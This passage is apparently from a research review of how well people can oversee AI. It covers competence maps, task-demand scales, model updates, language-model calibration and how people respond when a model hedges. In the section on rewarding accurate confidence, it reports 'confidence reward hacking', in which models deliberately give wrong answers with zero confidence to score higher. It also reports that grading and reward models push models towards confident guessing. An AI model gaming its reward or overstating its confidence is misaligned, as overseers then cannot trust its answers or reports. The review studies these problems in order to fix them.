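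| People with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and recommendations, after onboarding | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Onboarding significantly improved participants' accuracy with the AI on traffic lights but not on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that there was less to gain on the exam questions because GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than the participants and its explanations often included expressions of doubt. Recommendations on individual cases did not significantly help on either task, with or without onboarding.

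Every participant had also read a card that listed the AI's accuracy for several types of photograph, so the benefit of onboarding was in addition to any benefit from the card. Participants could not use part of the card. It gave the AI's accuracy as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none, but they were trying to find out whether there was a traffic light. An airport officer who knows only the scanner's hit rate has the same problem. An overseer needs categories that she can recognise before she knows the answer, and some of the card's other categories, such as daytime photographs, were of this kind.

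The accuracy of the automated maps is also unclear. The researchers planted known areas of strength and weakness in simulated results, then checked whether the groups their program found matched those areas. On a scale where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect match, the groups scored 0.02 for road photographs and 0.17 for exam questions. The lessons can still be useful if the groups reflect some real differences between people and the AI, but developers shouldn't assume that the program has found every serious weakness.

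### Language models and human expectations

Developers can collect test cases that cover most of what a traffic-light detector does, because it has only one task. People use language models for almost anything, so they often have to guess from a few answers where else a model will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this step from observed answers to expectations the *human generalization function*. They collected about 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks and found that the guesses were regular enough for software to predict.

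People's expectations about which abilities go together fit other people better than they fit language models. Someone who can solve a hard physics problem can almost certainly do simple arithmetic, but a model that solves the same problem may fail at the arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

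For example, suppose people have 100 questions, and a right answer is worth $1 while a mistake costs $20. A weak model fails so visibly on hard questions that people give it only 50 easy ones, and it gets 49 right. They gain $49 and lose $20, leaving them $29 ahead. A stronger model impresses them on hard questions, so they trust it with all 100, and it gets 93 right. They gain $93 but lose $140, leaving them $47 behind. The stronger model is much more accurate over the full set of questions, but people lose money because they rely on it too widely.

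Using a model only for easy questions does not rule out mistakes. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, tested several families of models and found that questions people consider easy are generally easier for models too. But the larger models, which had more training to follow instructions, made mistakes in every range of easy questions, and human supervisors could not be relied on to catch them in any of those ranges. This resembles the version of the Marvin game that people found hardest to learn, in which errors were common in one area but also occurred outside it.

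Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced those models too. The examples are anecdotal, so they do not show how often those models made such mistakes, let alone how often current models do.

### Scales for the demands of a task

If human ideas of difficulty are a poor guide, developers can try to measure more precisely what a task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents one attempt, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It rates each question on 18 scales, which cover the thinking and knowledge needed to answer it. A rating of 0 means the question makes almost no demand of that type, and the highest rating, 5+, has no upper limit.

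According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. That makes nearly 290,000 ratings, which language models produce by following written instructions for each scale. (For AI agents, evaluators often use the length of a task as a single measure of difficulty instead.)

Developers can then plot a model's success rate against each type of demand. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly when they need level 2 reasoning, 80% at level 3 and 50% at level 4, but only 50% when they need level 3 specialist knowledge. It would probably get a new tax question wrong if the question needed level 5 knowledge, even with only level 2 reasoning. To make such predictions, ADeLe trains a separate program, called an *assessor*, to estimate from a question's ratings whether a particular model will answer it correctly.

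Because the ratings describe a task's demands rather than its subject, an assessor can use them to make predictions about types of task that were not in the test set. An ordinary competence map can only mark those tasks "untested". But the prediction depends on the scales capturing whatever makes the new task hard, and on the language models rating it correctly. ADeLe's questions are also all text, so the ratings are of little use for predicting how a model will handle an X-ray.

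An assessor's accuracy is also hard to interpret, because an assessor that always predicts success can be right most of the time without identifying a single failure. *General Scales* also examines whether the assessors are calibrated and what makes some results unpredictable.

Few overseers could use 18 scales in their heads, and the Marvin experiments suggest that even a few extra features make a system's errors harder to learn. In practice, the overseer would probably see only the assessor's estimate for each question. This estimate is also a type of confidence score, but a separate program produces it from the model's record on other questions. ADeLe has not yet shown that it improves overseers' decisions.

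### When the model changes

An accurate description of where a model is competent can become wrong when developers replace the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats this as a problem of compatibility between an update and what users have learned to expect. Its measure of compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right, which Bansal, Nushi and colleagues also describe. They report that a more accurate update can make the human-AI team perform worse if it introduces errors where people have learned to trust the system.

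Suppose the old version of a system is right on 80 of 100 cases, and an overseer has learned exactly which 80. She accepts those answers and handles the other 20 herself, getting 18 right, for a total of 98. The new version is right on 85 cases, including 15 of the 20 she handles but only 70 of the 80 she accepts. If nobody tells her about the change, her total falls to 88, even though the system itself is right on five more cases.

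Updates can also leave an overseer doing work she no longer needs to do. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, for example, the best deferral rule sent far fewer statements to people. An overseer still using a map of GPT-4o's competence would therefore judge many statements herself that the new model judges better than she does.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues suggest training each update to avoid new errors on cases where users already trust the system, even if accuracy falls slightly. Cabrera and colleagues suggest publishing new behavior descriptions with each update. ADeLe could make this less work, because its ratings describe the questions and developers can reuse them for every new model. Developers still have to run the new model on the questions and train a new assessor, and overseers who learned through practice where the old model was competent may need new lessons.

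## How well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Nobody can test a language model on every kind of question it might be asked, so an overseer often has little to go by except the model's own confidence. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. Researchers have three main ways to get a confidence score from this process.

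Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its *token probabilities*. If a question has options labelled A to D, the probability of the token "B" serves as the confidence in B. Open questions are harder because the probability is for a specific wording, not for its meaning. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that could answer "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president". The probability of either phrase would understate the model's confidence in Washington. The paper's solution, called P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of the token "true".

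*Agreement* between repeated answers measures how consistent a model is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Low agreement would have been a good warning there. But when they asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", every answer was 2 or 3, so at least five of the ten answers were the same wrong number. Measuring agreement also takes more computation, since the model has to answer every question many times, and somebody has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

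*Verbalized confidence* is the number or phrase a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It takes little compute and works with any model that can follow the request. But the model generates "90%" in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number need not match its token probabilities, the level of agreement among its repeated answers, or its actual accuracy.

### Calibration before and after post-training

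Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of lettered multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. It was also sensitive to format, and got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, also separated right answers from wrong ones on open questions, and did so better when the model first saw many of its own alternative answers.

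"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (Kadavath et al., 2022) describes models trained to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right. The paper calls this P(IK), for "I know". Models trained to do this on trivia could partly tell which arithmetic and programming questions they would get right, but their probabilities on these new tasks were poorly calibrated.

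Good calibration is less surprising given how developers first train a language model. The model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a question recurs in the text, followed by answer A 70% of the time and by answer B 30%. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives A 95% has an average penalty of 0.93. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that this calibration extends from tokens to meanings. *Base models*, which have had only this first stage of training, were well calibrated when the researchers grouped answers by meaning, even if the models had a billion parameters or fewer.

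*Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, and usually makes calibration worse. The best-known example is GPT-4, whose calibration curve in OpenAI's technical report was close to ideal before post-training and visibly worse after it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the same change in six more recent open models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and the expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to the calibration error. The combined effect of post-training and the chat format varied widely between models. The calibration error of Llama 3.1 (70B) rose from 0.06 to 0.11, while that of the much smaller Gemma 3 (4B) rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

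The type of post-training affects calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The version trained to imitate example answers was better calibrated than the one also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). This fits the account above, because imitation uses the same logarithmic penalty as the first stage of training and DPO doesn't. The paper also finds that reasoning step by step before answering can break calibration, even in base models. Its theory is that a model is calibrated when it can predict, before it starts to write, how its possible answers would divide up by meaning, which it can't do if it has to work out the answer along the way.

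Some of the calibration lost in post-training is easy to restore. Kadavath and colleagues found that post-trained models looked badly calibrated but became fairly well calibrated on several tests after temperature scaling. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), temperature scaling cut the calibration error of a DPO-trained model only from 0.20 to 0.11, while a further round of training aimed at calibration cut it to 0.02. In the same paper, a model trained only to reduce its calibration error drifted towards random guessing, with a calibration error close to zero but only 25% of its answers correct.

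### Why post-training makes models overconfident

One explanation is that people prefer confident answers. In a common form of post-training, human raters choose between pairs of answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models tend to give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. The explanation is plausible because a rater who can't check a fact can still notice a hesitant tone. However, a bias in reward models is only indirect evidence about the raters.

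Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing pays however small p is. Suppose a wrong answer costs three points instead. Guessing then earns

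p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is above zero only if p exceeds 75%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 54 right and abstains on the rest. A second model gives the same 60 answers and guesses the other 40, getting 8 of them right. Under the usual grading, the second model scores 62 and the first scores 54, although the second gave 38 wrong answers and the first gave 6. If each wrong answer loses three points, the first model scores 36 and the second scores −52. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

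"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces false answers to pretraining, before grading has any effect. It proves that even a well-calibrated base model, trained on text without errors, will produce some. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because there is no pattern from which it could work them out. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the model would then drop in the rankings.

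Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of the main tests, so that a model can decide whether to answer. Evaluators could then compare its error rates at different penalties without asking it to state its confidence as a number. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under such rules, so their argument about incentives does not demonstrate that new tests would change models.

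*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of what right-or-wrong rewards do. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a reward. The training questions required facts from two paragraphs, but the researchers had sometimes removed one or both. With one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. But the confidence the model stated when asked had an AUROC of 0.50, which means it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model's calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, equal to the share of wrong answers, which is the result when a model states near-certainty every time.

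The token probabilities of the same model's answers were just as overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.36, but their AUROC was 0.72. The model's calculations therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong that its stated confidence did not reflect.

### Signals that do not reach the stated number

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked inside three open models with seven or eight billion parameters for information about how likely each model was to answer a question correctly. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right. While a model processes a question, each layer of the network holds thousands of numbers, and the study fitted a *probe*, a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts the success rate. In one model, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with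 the actual success rate, even though the model had not been asked how confident it was.

They fitted another probe to predict the confidence the model would state, and compared the two sets of weights. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for weights at right angles, stayed below 0.04, so the signal that tracked accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that produced the stated number. In a related comparison, the similarity between the directions for accuracy and confidence reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response.

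Miao and Ungar then changed the model's stated confidence by *steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal numbers while it writes. The pattern was the average difference between the model's internal state when it expressed high confidence and when it expressed low confidence. Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 65% without steering, and ranged from 23% to 99% depending on how much of the pattern they added or subtracted. To correct the stated confidence, they first let the model answer the question normally and use the probe to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. They then ask the model only for a confidence rating and steer it towards the probe's estimate. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

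Results from probes do not establish that models know when they are wrong and merely fail to say so, because a probe has to learn from questions with known answers and may not work on others. Damani and colleagues also fitted a simple probe to their model. Its calibration error was 0.10 on the kind of question it had learned from but 0.38 on unfamiliar ones, and its AUROC was barely above chance on both. P(IK) had a similar weakness. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor themselves, describes the field as divided. Some studies find behaviour that resembles self-monitoring, while others find that models are far from judging their own confidence effectively.

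Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a possible answer, presented either as the model's own earlier response or as something the user had written, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Models were more confident in an identically worded answer when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases such as "somewhat high". An overseer could use this effect without access to the model's internals, by pasting an answer back in as her own and asking the model to rate it.

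The size of the benefit is uncertain, however. The models rated all four options for every question, so three-quarters of those answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence would have tended to improve calibration. In ordinary use, a model rates only the answer it chose. For most of these models, that answer was right about 70–80% of the time, so there is less overconfidence to remove.

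### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also put confidence into the reward. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = z − (q − z)²

The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

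p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

A model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being right, p. The expected score is then p². A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Because p² rises with p, the model also scores higher by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

Small changes to the reward formula can make a wrong answer earn more than an honest attempt. If a developer doubles the weight of the Brier score and a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of zero, earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence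 Calibration*, and report that models did it selectively on practical datasets when the reward allowed it. They also prove which rewards avoid this incentive. The Brier score avoids it up to the weight that RLCR gives it, but the logarithmic score in its usual form does not, because its penalty for a confident error has no limit.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the tests that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose a model takes such a test at every threshold t from 0 to 1, answering whenever its stated confidence q is above t. If each test has a weight of 2(1 − t), the model's total score is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This total equals the RLCR reward, so a developer who uses RLCR is in effect testing the model with every possible penalty at once.

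With RLCR, the calibration error on familiar questions fell to 0.03, and accuracy was 62%, almost the same as with the right-or-wrong reward. The model wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Leaving out the analysis raised the error to 0.09 but cut response length by more than half. Asking the ordinary model to write a similar analysis barely helped, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

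Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used another form of the same reward and got similar results on factual questions. Calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.05 and the Brier score from 0.50 to 0.17, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. Stating 36% confidence for every answer would have given a worse Brier score, about 0.23, so the model had learned to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers also trained a model to insert a marker during its reasoning when a step seemed unreliable, early enough for a program to look up the missing fact. Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, which left 41% with no warning.

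### Unfamiliar questions

The gains shrink when the questions differ from those used in training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR and four similar methods, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general questions. The table compares their RLCR results with those of Damani and colleagues. "Familiar" means questions of the kind the model was trained on.

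| | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Damani and colleagues** | | | |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| **Wang, Luo and colleagues** | | | |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
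| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Extra training stage, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

On unfamiliar questions, RLCR gives clearly better calibration than the right-or-wrong reward, which made calibration worse in both studies. But its calibration error is still 0.21, so an overseer cannot take a stated confidence of 80% literally. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their model could still be highly confident in several answers that contradict each other.

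Wang, Luo and colleagues trace part of the problem to how models state confidence before reinforcement learning begins. At that point, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, and they gave high confidence to wrong answers too. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so a model that almost never states 30% has almost no chance to learn when 30% would be right. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was still limited to a few high values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

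Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a training stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 20 times out of 50, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at every target, so that it learns to state low confidence as well as high. It learns to copy the reasoning only from right answers. With this stage, all five methods had calibration errors of 0.17 to 0.19 on unfamiliar questions, compared with 0.24 to 0.48 without it.

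The AUROC improved much less, from 0.69 to 0.71 for RLCR. Much of the gain on unfamiliar questions therefore came from stating lower confidence overall, which helps an overseer decide how much to trust the model in general but not which answers to check.

### Commercial models

Most of these experiments used open models with between four and seventy billion parameters, because researchers can retrain them and read their internal numbers. The results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. An early result from GPT-4 was encouraging. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), exam answers that GPT-4 gave a probability of about 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers at a similar probability. However, these were token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, not confidence levels the model stated in conversation.

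Stated confidence can be much worse calibrated, even in later models. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested smaller versions of GPT-5 on labelling text for social scientists. On a task about humour, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.33. The researchers then used 1,000 examples with known answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into actual accuracy, and the error fell to 0.03. Any organisation with enough checked cases could do this, because it needs no access to the model's internals. But the Brier score after the correction was still 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The corrected confidence closely matched accuracy overall but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

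At least one company now sells a product meant to give calibrated probabilities. TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026 for use inside other software, for example to decide whether a customer should get a refund. The software supplies the possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each without writing any text. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, Jev is trained with the goal that answers given a probability of 80% are correct 80% of the time. TypeSafe has not published the training data or the exact reward.

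Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 papers on Jev and similar systems that appeared within nine days of Jev's release. Jev was fast and cheap, but less accurate than the strongest language models on harder tasks. Its calibration varied by task. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study of text annotation, Jev's confidence was better calibrated than the stated confidence of most of the language models tested, but worse than that of the best three. Temperature scaling alone put some cheap models ahead of Jev. On a task about recognising empathy, Jev was highly confident but did little better than someone who ignored the text.

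An average over many tasks can hide calibration errors on individual tasks. In one of the studies, which tested whether Jev could detect misbehaviour by other AI systems, the calibration error was 0.047 across all answers, but the median error for individual tests was 0.168. Suppose a system states 70% confidence on two tasks of equal size and is right 87% of the time on one and 53% on the other. Its combined accuracy is 70%, so it looks perfectly calibrated even though its stated confidence is off by 17 points on each task.

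The labels on the options mattered too. In one experiment, researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two options but kept each option's definition. The swap should have made no difference, but Jev's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.58. Tang and Zheng stress that nine days of research on one version of one product cannot settle how good such systems are, and TypeSafe has since released a newer version.

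The reviewed studies still suggest what an organisation would have to do before relying on such probabilities. In one, researchers used Jev to code reports of road crashes and compared its coding with 2,416 human judgments. Jev's probabilities implied that the features it was looking for were present 4.8% of the time, but the true figure was 2.7%. Correcting the probabilities with separate data cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. The researchers also calculated that, for 90% of the flags to be right, a person would need to review 0.8% of the records Jev had flagged across all features together, but as many as 72% for some individual features.

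## How people respond when a language model expresses doubt

Most people who use a language model never see its token probabilities. They judge an answer by its wording, so a model whose internal confidence is accurate can still mislead them if it always sounds sure. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. They had 301 Americans read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

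In one group, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. For the other 179, the researchers told the models to write as if they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The table's last column covers only the cases in which this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
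| **Calibration error** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the exam questions. For GPT-4o mini, the choice of questions may explain some of this overestimate. The model got 85% of a larger set of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment, because the researchers had picked similar numbers of questions at every level of model confidence. Readers who expected its usual accuracy would therefore have overestimated how well it did in the experiment.

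Longer explanations made readers more confident, apparently because they took length as a sign of accuracy, but did not make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Across the three models, readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

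Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed roughly a third to two-thirds of the gap in AUROC. This result was simulated, because each person saw hedges unrelated to the model's confidence, and the researchers then kept only the ratings where the two matched. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average over all possible cut-offs was an AUROC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20, still better than with ordinary explanations.

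As with the LSAT questions, knowing that an answer was doubtful did not make readers' own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Readers agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they changed its answer they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 online participants eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers, with links, that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

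For two of the groups, half the answers opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like...".

| | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answer (out of 5) | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
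| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's confidence in the AI and agreement with its answers, and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges moved all three in the same direction, but not significantly. People's average confidence in their own final answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Within both groups that saw hedges, though, people were slightly less confident in their final answers when the AI hedged (4.26 compared with 4.42 out of 5 for first-person hedges, and 4.18 compared with 4.36 for impersonal ones).

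The evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones is weaker, because the two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Impersonal hedges even came with a larger drop in agreement between unhedged and hedged answers. Agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9% in the impersonal group and from 79.5% to 73.4% in the first-person group.

When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's own limits, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal hedges. Those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

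The people without AI did best, mainly because the AI was wrong half the time and its answers made people less likely to search. Those without AI based 93% of their answers on their own internet search, compared with 19% for those who saw unhedged AI answers. Hedges partly reversed this effect. In the first-person group, people reported using their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

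### Doubt about everything and doubt about the wrong answers

Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges could help only by making people more careful in general, which is useful when half the answers are wrong but may not be when most are right.

In exploratory results, first-person hedges lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong.

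| Answers with a hedge | People's accuracy, first-person hedges | People's accuracy, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 82.4% |
| All 100 | 81.8% | 76.1% |
| 15 of the 20 wrong ones and 20 of the 80 right ones | 83.1% | 82.3% |
| Only the 20 wrong ones | 84.2% | 85.4% |

Hedging every answer would make people less accurate, because they would lose more by doubting right answers than they gained by catching wrong ones. Hedging only the wrong answers would help. The row with 15 wrong and 20 right answers corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75, about what Steyvers and colleagues found for the models' internal confidence. In that row, hedging helps very little or not at all. A real system might do better, because people who learned that its hedges were dependable would probably respond to them more strongly. Still, evidence that hedges reduce agreement is not enough to show that they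 improve decisions.

In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) had 240 people predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. Telling people that the AI's prediction was uncertain made them rely on it less, and it lowered reliance more when the stated reason was randomness in the data than when it was gaps in what the model had learned. Arguably, gaps should lower reliance more, since a person cannot predict random variation any better than the AI can but may well know something the model has not learned.

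### Doubt about parts of an answer

A long answer can contain one doubtful claim among several reliable ones, and a single hedge does not show the reader which claim to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays on 192 people, using medical questions like those of Kim and colleagues. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and again half were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw one percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. A fourth saw the answer with its less probable words shaded red.

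Shading individual words to show uncertainty made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty information. The shading was based on token probabilities, which measure how predictable a word is, not whether the claim is true. Readers may have taken unshaded text as confirmed. Some found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

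The diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. People opened a link for 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web for 24.7%, down from 34.2%. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that people judging an AI's verdicts on factual claims consulted the source documents in every condition, but less often when they also had a written explanation.

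A single percentage for the whole answer did not significantly change agreement or checking, though it made people slightly less confident in their own answers. No display improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups.

The displays differed in their level of detail, their graphics and their methods of estimating uncertainty. The diagram also laid out arguments, so its effect on checking may have come more from those arguments than from the percentages. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to test what current models produce, so they did not select scores for accuracy, and people may have had little to gain from the scores.

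These participants may also have over-relied on the AI less to begin with. Without any uncertainty display, they agreed with the AI 67% of the time, compared with 81% in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Nearly all had a university degree, and many said they already knew that language models make things up.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Overseers can also express doubt by declining to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI changes how often people do so. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

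The table shows how often they did so. In the last three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Their results are in brackets.

| How people got the AI's advice | Participants | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request, from a live model | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| On request, from saved answers | 310 | 44% | 3% |
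| The same, with confidence ratings | 812 | 17% (21%) | 1% (2%) |
| The same, with reminders of the payments and no ratings | 843 | 32% (41%) | 2% (8%) |
| Shown automatically | 853 | 35% (39%) | 1% (7%) |

The AI's advice was nearly always wrong. When no money was at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so some of them must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Yet people with AI had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

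Payments made people ask for advice less often and made those with AI more accurate, but most still answered when they should have declined. In the experiment with reminders, people with AI were right 16% of the time, declined 8% of the time, and were wrong the other 76%. At ten cents a question, that works out to an average loss of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

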